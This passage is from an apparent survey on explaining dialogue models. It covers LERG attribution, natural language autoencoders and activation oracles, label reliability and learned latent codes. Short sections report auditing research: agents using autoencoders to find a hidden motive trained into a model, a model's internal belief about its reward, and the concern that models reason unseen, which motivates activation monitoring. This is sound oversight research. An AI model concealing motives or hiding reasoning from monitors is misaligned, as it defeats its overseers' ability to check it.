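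*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) presents LERG, which extends two older explanation methods, LIME and the Shapley value, to dialogue. Researchers had mostly used these methods on classifiers, programs that pick one answer from a short list. LERG is "local" because it explains one reply at a time, not the model in general.

### LIME and the Shapley value

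LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes random selections of words from a text and records the probability the classifier assigns to its original answer each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each word adds a fixed amount to that probability or subtracts one from it. If deleting "dull" from a film review usually makes the answer "negative" less likely, "dull" gets a positive amount. Versions closer to the original text count for more in the fit, because the formula only has to match the classifier on texts similar to the original.

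The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In a text classifier, the words are the players and the classifier's probability is the winnings. To find one word's share, the method adds it to every possible selection of the other words, measures how much the probability rises each time, and takes a weighted average. A word that matters only in combination with another therefore gets some credit. The other 19 words of a 20-word text form more than half a million selections, so in practice programs use a random sample.

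### How LERG scores a reply

A classifier gives one answer, whereas a dialogue system chooses each token of a reply from a vocabulary of many thousands. Tuan and colleagues treat each of these choices as a separate prediction. For a message of M tokens and a reply of N tokens, their method, LERG, returns M × N scores, one for each pair of message token and reply token.

Differences in probability would make those scores hard to compare. Suppose the model gives "you" a probability of 0.9 and "luck" a probability of 0.05. Deleting a word from the message can lower the probability of "luck" by at most 0.05, even if the deletion makes "luck" ten times less likely. LERG uses proportional changes instead, so a fall from 0.05 to 0.005 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

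One version, LERG_L, fits a linear formula as LIME does. The more successful version, LERG_S, follows the Shapley value:

Φᵢⱼ = E[ log P(yⱼ | x̃ ∪ {xᵢ}, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ]

Here xᵢ is a token of the message, yⱼ is a token of the reply, x̃ is a random selection of the message's other tokens, and E is the average over many such selections. A positive score means that xᵢ made yⱼ more likely.

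This example uses a version of the concert conversation in which the message has only two segments, "I finally got tickets for Saturday's concert" (tickets) and "but I've caught a cold" (cold). The reply is "What bad luck. Will you still go to the concert?" The numbers below are invented. The four middle columns give the probability of a reply word when the model receives different parts of the message.

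| Reply word | Neither segment | Tickets only | Cold only | Both | Score for tickets | Score for cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.35 | 2.43 |
| still | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| concert | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.34 | 0.35 |

The cold's score for the word "bad" is the average of two logarithms. Without the tickets, adding the cold raises the probability of "bad" from 0.02 to 0.16, a factor of 8, whose natural logarithm is 2.08. With the tickets present, the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.16, a factor of 16, whose logarithm is 2.77. The average is 2.43. The tickets get a negative score because good news on its own makes "bad" less likely. The two scores add up to 2.08, the logarithm of the factor by which "bad" is more likely after the full message than after an empty one. Tuan and colleagues prove that LERG's scores approximately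 have this property for a whole reply.

The word "still" depends equally on both segments, since it makes sense only with an outing and an obstacle. LERG can therefore detect the link to the cold, which the plan omits.

The formula can also underestimate the influence of part of the message when that part has already shaped an earlier word of the reply. For example, when LERG deletes the cold from the message, the model still receives the earlier words of the reply, including "What bad luck", which suggest an obstacle. The word "still" therefore remains fairly probable, and the formula gives the cold too low a score.

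For real messages, Tuan and colleagues drew 1,000 altered versions and changed at most half of the tokens in each. They set this cap to limit the effect of mutilated sentences, which are unlike anything in the model's training data.

### How well the scores held up

Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two language models they had finetuned on *DailyDialog*. The models had perplexities of 12.35 and 11.83, meaning they were about as uncertain at each token as if they had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

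The *necessity* test removes the highest-scoring tokens from the message and measures how much the perplexity of the reply rises. If the scores are right, it should rise more than when tokens are removed at random. LERG_S did 12.8% better on this test than an unweighted Shapley value calculated from plain probabilities, and LERG_L did 2.2% better than LIME. The *sufficiency* test keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. On this test, LERG_S and LERG_L did 5.1% and 3.4% better than the same respective baselines.

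When the tokens that LERG_S ranked lowest were deleted from the message, the reply's perplexity sometimes even fell below its value for the full message. Tuan and colleagues conclude that LERG_S finds the relevant tokens and drops those that add uncertainty. But LERG_S calculates its scores from the probability of the same reply, so the tokens it ranks lowest are the ones that make the reply less likely, and deleting them should lower the perplexity. Both tests also measure changes in log-probability, which LERG_S itself uses, and this gives it an advantage over methods based on other quantities.

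In a user study, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw only the top fifth of the words in a message and chose the best of four replies. In the instructions' example, the visible words were "roses cost", with gaps around them, and the right choice was "They are only $20 a dozen." The study covered 200 conversations, with three workers for each conversation and method.

| Method that selected the words | Correct reply chosen |
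|---|---|
| Attention weights | 34.75% |
| Random selection | 36.15% |
| Gradients | 42.52% |
| LIME | 46.37% |
| LERG_L | 47.97% |
| Unweighted Shapley value | 53.65% |
| LERG_S | 56.03% |

Tuan and colleagues compare the 56% for LERG_S with the 25% that workers would get by guessing. Random selection is the fairer comparison, because any fifth of a message reveals something about its topic. LERG_S scored about 20 percentage points higher than random selection. It beat the Shapley value by 2.4 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with 600 answers per method.

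The study also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a faithful method that selected an odd cue, such as a comma, would have confused the workers.

### The reply that LERG explains

In all these experiments, LERG explained the probability the model assigned to the human reply in the test data, not to a reply the model had generated. Tuan and colleagues chose this because a generated reply is only one sample of the many a model could give, and because errors build up during generation. They treat the model as estimating how certain the human reply is, and explain that estimate.

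Suppose the model replies "Great, have fun!" to the concert message, while the person in the test data wrote "What bad luck." LERG could correctly show that the mention of the cold made "bad" more likely. But this would not explain the model's tactless reply, which is the one a developer would want to investigate.

A developer could apply the formula to the model's own reply instead of a human one, and in a live system the model's reply would be the only one available. The reported results don't show how well the scores work in that case. A generated reply might depend on stray cues that the human reply does not.

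### LERG scores and planning labels

Tuan and colleagues were partly inspired by dialogue systems with controllable labels, and they cite Xu and colleagues' dialogue acts as an earlier form of explanation. They object that such systems still rely on complex networks and so are not fully interpretable. This is true, but their own method, LERG, leaves the network just as opaque, because it links input words to output words without describing the steps between them.

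LERG calculates its scores from the complete reply, so the scores cannot influence that reply, and editing them does not steer the model. A planning label, by contrast, is given to the generator before it produces the reply. A developer can add LERG to a finished model without changing how the model behaves, whereas a system with planning labels needs its own training.

LERG and planning labels also explain different things. LERG can show that "concert" in the reply depended on "concert" in the message, but it has no labels for a question, a change of subject or an attempt to comfort someone. In one of Tuan and colleagues' examples, "thanks" in the reply depends on "would like" in the message. They classify this as sociability, a category they supplied themselves after examining the scores. A planning label such as *question* names a communicative function, but it doesn't show which part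 of the message led to the question.

Planning labels and LERG scores can also be wrong in different ways. Testing a planning label means changing it and checking whether the reply changes, while testing a LERG score means deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the reply becomes less probable. LERG scores already have some experimental support because each one averages over many such deletions, whereas a planning label comes with no experiment.

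However, LERG's built-in experiment doesn't settle the matter, because an average over damaged messages can misrepresent what happens with the intact one, particularly when words have a combined effect. Tuan and colleagues advise treating the scores as a reference and not relying on them fully. In one of their examples, LERG linked "carry" in one text to "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage" in the other, although a complete explanation would have grouped the words for carry-on luggage together. They note that such an error could come from the explanation method or from the model.

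In a system like that of Zheng and colleagues, a developer could combine the two approaches by scoring the plan's tokens as inputs, along with the user's words. If the token *question* scored near zero for every word of the reply, the generator would probably have written the same question without it.

### Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest way to get an explanation from a current language model is to ask for one after it answers. Unlike LERG's explanations, this one can state purposes ("I wanted to show sympathy and find out your plans"). But as an earlier section explained, it need not be based on whatever produced the answer.

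In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic identify two problems with asking a model, after a conversation, whether it had suspected it was being tested. The model could reread the entire conversation and put together clues that it had not combined when it was answering. The researchers would also have to rely on the model to answer honestly.

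The first problem arises even with an honest model. When a user asks "Why did you want to know if I'd still go?", the model searches the conversation for an explanation. It will find the cold, whether or not the cold affected the original question. It could give much the same explanation for a reply that a person had typed in its place.

### Tracing causes inside the model

Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. An attribution graph estimates how particular features contributed to an output. These features come from a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. LERG, by comparison, relates only the input to the reply.

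Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph indicated that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention tested the explanation drawn from the graph, since the answer could have stayed the same.

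Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best standard available but note two drawbacks. The features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original, so they may not match the original's components. Each graph also takes much human work, which rules the method out for everyday use on a system that answers millions of people.

### Turning internal activity into text

A newer group of tools translates activations directly into sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles matched or exceeded the best existing methods on benchmarks for auditing (investigating a model for hidden problems).

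Activation oracles' answers need checking, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave a made-up, unrelated story about memorable brand names. The team's simple training method probably made both faults worse. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that some oracles' activations also contain a signal of uncertainty that their stated confidence does not reflect.

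Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main proposal, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), dispenses with the question. It consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description z of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction R(z):

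L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation among activations. The reconstruction objective does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The descriptions stay in English because the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model and then penalise it for moving too far from that style.

NLAs can help explain odd replies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it began to reply. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

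Another experiment examined a plan that the model had never written down. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the line on the new rhyme, though some endings were strange ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model.

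Adding "mouse" to the description could have just made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activation to match, odd numbers became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state influenced the choice, but point out that the edit would have had the same effect if that state were a representation of the instructions or a mere tendency towards certain outputs. The setting was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public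 interface.

In a more practical test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA discovered the motive in only 12–15% of attempts, but agents without one did so in less than 3%.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain made-up claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were either unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had been reading. Even so, a separate language model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

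One of their examples shows how both results can be true. The source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA wrote that the person's "actual full name" was Kristopher Ellis, then offered other names. Each name is wrong, but together they convey that the text is giving someone's real name. This helps the reconstructor, so training can reward the invented names.

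Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Their modified training method, Flow-NLA, limited this increase while keeping much of the gain in useful information. Both teams compared the descriptions with the text the model had read, which is much easier to check than the model's computation. A claim can fit the text without describing anything that affected the reply, and an unsupported claim could still reflect something in the activation.

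Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these themes are more often true than isolated details, and they confirm important findings by other methods. Simpler tools may produce fewer made-up details. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that uses a fixed linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

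Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team wants better tools for reading activations because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its words may miss more. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

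## What the labels mean and how accurately they are assigned

The designers' first premise is that a label means what its name suggests. Whether this is true depends on how the labels in the training data were assigned. In both chat systems, classifiers trained on human labels assigned most of the training labels. Human labelers and classifiers both make mistakes, and the model that writes the replies learns from the resulting labels.

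### From a sample to a whole corpus

The three people who labelled the 500 dialogues for the 2018 system often disagreed, and Xu and colleagues kept the disagreements in the training data. If two annotators chose "keep the context, statement" and the third chose "switch the context, statement", the classifier learned to give the first label a probability of 67% and the second 33%. They trained it on 3,280 utterances and tested it on 586 from other dialogues, where it was right 70.1% of the time. Labelling every utterance "keep the context, statement", the most common act, would have been right about 56% of the time.

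The classifier then labelled nine million dialogues with an average of 7.68 turns, or about 69 million utterances. At the same error rate, about 20 million of them would have the wrong act. One mistake can also lead to another, because the classifier uses its own label for one utterance when it labels the next.

For the 2021 system, Zheng and colleagues labelled the X-WEIBO conversations using classifiers trained on human labels from other datasets. They trained one classifier on 101,000 sentences from *DailyDialog* to recognise acts, and another on 80,000 sentences from two other collections to recognise emotions. *DailyDialog* is in English and X-WEIBO is in Chinese, but they don't explain how they dealt with the difference in language. They acknowledge that the training data differ from the X-WEIBO conversations, so they asked three annotators to judge 1,000 X-WEIBO sentences and took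 the majority view.

| | Acts, 2018 | Acts, 2021 | Emotions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement among annotators (kappa) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Classifier accuracy on its test data | 70.1% | 84.6% | 63.7% |
| Automatic labels in the corpus that people confirmed | not reported | 88.7% | 77.5% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that their automatic labels are of relatively high quality. That is a fair description of the act labels, but it overstates the quality of the emotion labels, since people rejected more than one in five of them.

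Topic words come straight from the utterance, so the label *concert* is correct whenever the word occurs. But a complaint about a phone bill that mentions concert tickets in passing can get the same topic word as an utterance about a concert.

### What kappa measures

Raw agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two annotators label 100 replies as *statement* or *question* and agree on 80. If each of them uses both labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 replies by labelling at random. If each uses *statement* 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68, because both would pick *statement* for 64 replies and *question* for 4. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators used:

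κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first pair has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60, while the second has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.38, although it agreed on as many replies.

Fleiss' kappa, which Xu and colleagues used, extends this to three or more annotators. The shares of their seven acts imply a chance agreement of about 0.36, so a kappa of 0.45 means that any two annotators gave the same act to about 65% of the utterances. A classifier accuracy of 70.1% is respectable because much of the uncertainty was already in the human labels, and a better classifier could not have removed it.

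Zheng and colleagues used free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, regardless of how often annotators use each label. By that measure, the 2018 annotators would score about 0.59 instead of 0.45. The emotion labels' score of 0.49 therefore indicates less agreement than a direct comparison with the table's other scores suggests.

Part of the disagreement in 2018 probably comes from the definitions. A statement that keeps the context may comment on the previous utterances, and an answer that keeps the context may be any response to them, so most comments fit both definitions. The line between keeping and switching context is also unclear. In a sample dialogue, two people discuss the Great Wall of China, and one remarks that it was very crowded on their last visit. The annotator labelled this as a switch, but someone else could reasonably have called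 it a continuation, since both speakers are still talking about the Wall. Xu and colleagues rely on this distinction when they explain that their system is trying to move to a new topic.

Other acts are much easier to recognise. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators applied 56 act labels and reached an overall kappa of 0.457, almost the same as in the 2018 study. Agreement on individual acts ranged from 0.858 for negative answers to 0.203 for defending or explaining oneself, with yes-no questions at 0.697. Annotators can usually recognise a negative answer or a yes-no question from its wording, but they have to infer why a speaker is explaining something. For acts with low agreement, the researchers treat a classifier's score as a measure of agreement with their labelling scheme, not of correctness.

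### What the generator learns from imperfect labels

The generator is not given the annotators' definitions. It learns what *question* means from the replies that the classifier labelled *question*. The effect of the classifier's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random mistakes weaken the link between label and reply, so if *question* often comes before a statement in the training data, the generator tends to rely on the label less.

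Consistent mistakes change what the label means. Suppose the classifier always labels "You must be joking" as a question. The generator will learn that this reply suits the plan *question*, and will be following its plan correctly when it gives that reply. A reader who takes the label in its ordinary sense will misunderstand the plan. Researchers can easily miss this shift when they grade the replies with the same classifier.

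Even when assigned correctly, the label *question* means different things in the two systems, which readers could learn only from the definitions. Xu and colleagues count rhetorical questions as questions, whereas in the *DailyDialog* scheme a question that really gives information is an *inform*. "Who doesn't love a free concert?" would be a *question* in the first system and probably an *inform* in the second.

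Understanding variables have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues compared their model's labels for utterances in the dialogue history with the classifiers' labels. The model's F1 score, which measures agreement on a scale up to 100, was 93.0 for acts and 77.6 for emotions. They conclude that the model can summarise the dialogue history reliably, but these scores measure how well it imitates the classifiers, which make mistakes of their own. If the model matches the emotion classifier about 78% of the time, people agree with the classifier about 78% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then only around 60% of the model's emotion labels would match human judgement. This estimate is rough because an F1 score is not exactly a percentage of matches.

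### Utterances that do two things at once

The label for the user's mood depends partly on punctuation. Zheng and colleagues' program splits utterances at full stops and other marks that end a sentence, then gives each sentence one act and one emotion. "I finally got tickets for Saturday's concert, but I've caught a cold" contains good and bad news in a single sentence, so the program cannot label it with both *happiness* and *sadness*. If the user had put a full stop after "concert", the message could have received both labels.

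In *Multifunctionality and Multidimensional Dialogue Act Annotation*, the linguist Harry Bunt distinguishes functions that follow one another within a turn from functions that an utterance has simultaneously. Splitting a turn into smaller pieces separates only the first kind. In one of his examples of simultaneous functions, a traveller asks for the time of the first train to the airport on Sunday morning and hears, "On Sunday morning the first train to the airport is at 5.32." The sentence answers the question. By repeating the question's words, the speaker also shows that they understood it, and by pausing at the end they hand the turn back.

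Bunt found that whole turns have about five functions on average, and that even carefully chosen segments usually have two or three. *Multifunctionality in dialogue* reports an average between 1.8 and 3.5, depending on what counts as a function. Bunt counts conservatively. For example, he does not also count a promise as a statement, because informing the other person of the commitment is part of promising. To capture the multiple functions, he labels each segment separately for several aspects of the conversation, such as the task, feedback and turn-taking.

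Some acts in the 2018 scheme cover two functions at once, such as "switch the context, answer". But none covers a statement followed by a question, so the label for a reply such as "What bad luck. Will you still go to the concert?" describes only half of it.

Strategy labels for emotional support have the same problem, because human supporters often combine strategies in one turn. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one human response that used seven. Earlier systems learned to produce one strategy and one utterance at a time. A single label is accurate but incomplete for a response that comforts someone and then makes a suggestion.

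Labelling the whole sequence can produce too many labels for a model to learn each one well. Bai and colleagues still had 193 different sequences after merging repeated strategies, and one of their models, which treated each sequence as a single label, used only 23 of them. Stolcke and colleagues had faced the same problem earlier, and merged 220 combinations of tags into 42 acts.

Bai and colleagues' results also show why a mismatch with the gold plan may not be a mistake. The model that best reproduced the human supporters' strategies matched their exact sequence 19% of the time, but six raters with a background in psychology gave its replies the lowest average score in the study, 3.80 out of 7. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human sequence only 4% of the time but scored 5.60, well above the 4.42 for the human replies. The test covered just 25 conversations, and the raters said they tended to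 favour long, comprehensive responses. Still, a person in distress can often be helped in several ways, and the gold plan records only one. A label can describe a reply correctly even if a human supporter would have chosen another strategy.

### Labels assigned by large language models

Today a developer would probably ask a large language model to label the corpus instead of training a small classifier. This can work well if the scheme is clear. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), two people and GPT-4o labelled 105 turns using the same definitions and examples. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.844 between the two people, 0.822 between GPT-4o and one of them, and 0.769 between GPT-4o and the other.

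Such figures may fall when the conversations change. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains students' conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers refined the label definitions until two annotators reached a kappa of 0.788 on the detailed labels. On new conversations, four annotators reached only 0.538, and agreement between people and a language model was 0.49. The researchers had expected some decline because some of the new utterances were ambiguous and fitted several labels.

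A language model may also label the same message differently each time it is run. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used Gemini to sort messages from a game of deception into five kinds of speech act. In a sample of 50 messages, Gemini's labels matched people's labels as often as two people's labels matched each other (72%). But when the researchers ran it three times on 34,882 messages, all three labels were identical for only 40.9% of them. Two of the three matched for nearly all the rest, so two runs gave the same label about 60% of the time on average. The researchers considered this consistent enough for studying overall patterns.

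Newer models still have this problem. In *EduBehaviors* (2026), five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Luna, judged whether short descriptions applied to what teachers said in class. Their median Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa, was 0.52.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about fine-grained strategy labels. It studies conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Three open language models labeled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns, choosing from 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus 9 labels for things like greetings. Petrova and colleagues had started with 45 strategies and merged those they could hardly tell apart.

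| Level of detail | Kappa between pairs of models | All three models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual strategies | 0.38–0.54 | 34.1% of turns |
| Categories of strategy | 0.44–0.62 | 47.5% of turns |
| Persuasion or conversation management | 0.66–0.75 | not reported |

The models differed most on similar strategies, such as appeals to reason and appeals to credibility. Each turn also had to have exactly one label, even if it contained several strategies. For example, a persuader might say that children are dying of hunger and then ask, "Don't you want to help stop that?" Petrova and colleagues give this as a typical case of guilt induction, but it is also a question and an appeal to empathy.

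An expert who reviewed 100 of the automatic labels accepted 84. The expert was checking proposed labels rather than choosing them independently, and people may accept a label they would not have picked themselves. This may partly explain why the acceptance rate is much higher than the agreement between models. If Zheng and colleagues' annotators could see the automatic labels, it may also help explain why they confirmed more of them than expected from the classifiers' test scores.

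Despite the disagreement, conversations labeled as containing guilt induction ended in a donation about 23 percentage points less often than the others, whichever of the three models assigned the labels. The models gave this label to 104, 35 and 36 conversations, and all three agreed on only 16. Noisy labels can still reveal a pattern across a thousand conversations because many of the errors average out, but an explanation of a single reply depends on that reply's label, so an error there is not averaged out.

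Similar doubts apply to current systems in which a language model writes a strategy name before its reply. Bai and colleagues left the definitions of the strategies out of their prompt because including them could make the results worse. The model therefore relies on two examples and on what it has learned about words such as "reassurance". It may use these words sensibly, but its usage may still differ from the definitions in the annotators' manual.

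### Codes that a model learns by itself

If named labels are this unreliable, a model could instead learn its own categories of reply, called latent actions, which are codes with no names given in advance. *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi, 2018) requires an interpretable code to capture salient features of the reply and to mean the same in every context. If code 3 meant an apology in one conversation and a joke in another, nobody could work out its meaning by collecting the replies assigned to it.

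Each code is a short series of digits. In one experiment it had three digits with five possible values each, which allows 125 codes, and "How are you?" became 1-4-2. A recognition network reads a reply and assigns the code. A second network receives only the code and has to produce text from it, which is impossible unless the code contains useful information. This network has to reconstruct the reply in one version of the method, DI-VAE, and predict the sentences before and after the reply in the other, DI-VST.

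The usual way of training such a pair of networks often fails, because the second network learns to write likely sentences and ignores the code. Zhao and colleagues traced this to a penalty in the training objective. Averaged over the data, the penalty has two parts:

E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(Z, X) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the probability that the recognition network gives to code z for reply x, q(z) is the average of that probability over all replies, and p(z) is a target distribution in which every code is equally common. KL measures how far one distribution is from another. I(Z, X) is the amount of information that the code carries about the reply, so the usual objective penalises codes for being informative. Zhao and colleagues removed that part and kept the other, which only discourages the network from overusing some codes:

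objective = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

On a standard collection of English text, this raised the information in the codes from 0.286 to 1.18 and lowered the perplexity of the reconstructed sentences from 70.8 to 52.5.

In the dialogue system, a planner predicts a code from the conversation, and a generator writes the reply from the conversation and the code. During training, the generator receives an additional penalty if the recognition network finds a different code in the reply. With this penalty, DI-VAE codes could be recovered from about 94% of replies on each of three sets of dialogues, and DI-VST codes from 61% of replies on telephone conversations. This test used the same recognition network that had defined the codes.

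The recognition network receives only the reply, not the conversation, so a given sentence always gets the same code, even though its function can depend on what came before. "Yes" can answer a question or accept an offer. "I'm going to study English this summer" changes the subject after a remark about Tokyo but not after a question about summer courses. A code based on the sentence alone cannot record that difference, whereas Xu and colleagues' labels are designed to.

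### Finding out what a code means

Zhao and colleagues first compared their codes with existing human labels, using a score called homogeneity. The score is 1 if all the replies with a given code have the same human label, and 0 if the codes give no information about the labels. The codes partly matched the labels for dialogue acts (what a sentence does), with scores from 0.18 to 0.48 depending on the dataset and the version of the method. They hardly matched the emotion labels in *DailyDialog*, where the scores were 0.09 and 0.12.

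They then had two experts name the codes, using dialogues between drivers and an in-car assistant. The experts read five utterances for each code and gave it a name, such as "scheduling" or "requests". Crowd workers saw the name with five other utterances from the same code, mixed with some from outside it, and selected those that fitted the name. The match rate was 71.3% for DI-VAE and 74.9% for DI-VST. The workers' kappas were 0.52 and 0.48, similar to the agreement among Xu and colleagues' annotators on which act to choose. One code named "requests" included both "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please".

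In *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, Hudeček and Dušek (2022) had in mind a call centre with many transcripts and records of database queries but nobody to label what the staff were doing. Their model learns codes for the system's replies only, since customers and staff behave differently. To interpret the codes, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-no tests, that uses them to predict a known action, such as querying the database, offering a restaurant or giving details.

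On restaurant dialogues, the tree identified the right action 75% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common action. On a larger collection that also covered hotels, attractions and transport, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 32%. A tree with at most four levels, short enough for a person to follow, reached 73% on the restaurant data. Hudeček and Dušek also had an expert assign an action to each complete code after reading sample utterances. This mapping was right 59% of the time, perhaps because the expert, unlike the tree, could not use individual parts of a code.

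The restaurant data had no action labels, so Hudeček and Dušek wrote rules to assign them. Their model can learn without labels, but explaining its codes with these labels still requires a list of named actions and some examples of each.

The version of their model with the most readable codes gave worse replies. In a second version, the generator could use attention to look back at individual words of the user's message. Among restaurant replies that mentioned specific details, the share with the right details rose from 24% to 81%, but the tree's accuracy fell from 75% to 62%. Hudeček and Dušek explain that attention lets the model bypass the codes, so the codes don't need to store as much information.

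### Named labels or learned codes

Zheng and colleagues argue that emotions, acts and topic words are easier to interpret than learned codes. These named labels are easier to read, but they can still be wrong, because people choose the names first and a classifier may then attach one to the wrong reply. A learned code cannot be assigned wrongly, since the recognition network that assigns it also defines the category, but people may give it a misleading name. In both cases, someone has to judge whether a word such as "request" fits a particular utterance, and people often disagree about that.

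Learned codes make most sense when a company has many transcripts of similar conversations and no suitable list of acts. They can also reveal distinctions that a general-purpose list would miss. For example, in Zhao and colleagues' in-car dialogues, which cover narrow tasks, one code covered giving the location of a place and another covered giving the user's own details. Neither study had people name the codes for open-ended chat, but the low scores for emotion suggest that the codes would leave out much of what interests a reader.

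Named labels seem the better choice there, mainly because a developer can measure their errors and correct some of them. Clearer definitions would help reduce these errors, as would allowing more than one label per sentence and having people check the labeling without seeing the automatic label. These checks also show which labels are reliable. The label for a planned yes-no question is fairly reliable, but a label for a planned emotion or change of context needs to be checked against the reply. With learned codes, a developer may have to name and check the categories again each time the model is retrained.

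## Whether the reply changes when the plan changes

A label can be accurate and still have no effect on the reply, so the designers' second premise, that the reply depends on the plan, needs its own test. The direct test is to change only the plan and see whether the reply changes.

### The plan-replacement test

Suppose the planner chooses plan s for a conversation c. A researcher replaces s with another plan s′, keeps the conversation as it is, and runs the generator again. The effect of the replacement is

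effect = Pr(reply fits s′ | c, s′) − Pr(reply fits s′ | c, s)

Researchers can measure the probability that the reply fits a new plan when the generator receives that plan, then subtract the probability that it fits the new plan when the generator receives the planner's original choice. They can average this difference over many conversations.

In the example below, the planner chose *inform* in each of 100 conversations, and a researcher replaced it with *question*. The numbers are invented.

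| Generator | Replies with a question under *inform* | Replies with a question under *question* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the plan | 30 | 85 | 55 points |
| Ignores the plan | 30 | 30 | 0 points |
| Nearly always asks something | 88 | 90 | 2 points |

The generator in the last row produces the requested question most often, but the plan has almost no effect on whether it does. Ranking the generators by how often their replies match their plans would put this one first.

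Many systems choose words partly at random, so a reply can change between two runs with the same plan. The test therefore has to count how often a property appears across many replies, not just check whether the wording differs. Each reply also has to be judged on whether it fits its plan, preferably by a person rather than the classifier that labelled the training data. The new plans should include some that don't suit the conversation. A generator can easily follow a plan to make a statement or ask a question in reply to the concert message, because either would suit it. To show what the generator does when the plan and the message conflict, the test needs a plan such as *happiness*.

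*LIFT* (2025), which trains language models to rely more on their written reasoning, uses a measure that needs no judge. It takes a question q, the reasoning r and the model's answer a, and replaces one step to give altered reasoning r⁽ⁱ⁾. The score is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the same answer:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

The same calculation would work for a dialogue plan. If putting new topic words in the plan cut the probability of the reply "Will you still go to the concert?" from 0.02 to 0.001, the score would be the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. This would show that the reply depended on the plan, but not that the plan's labels mean what they appear to mean.

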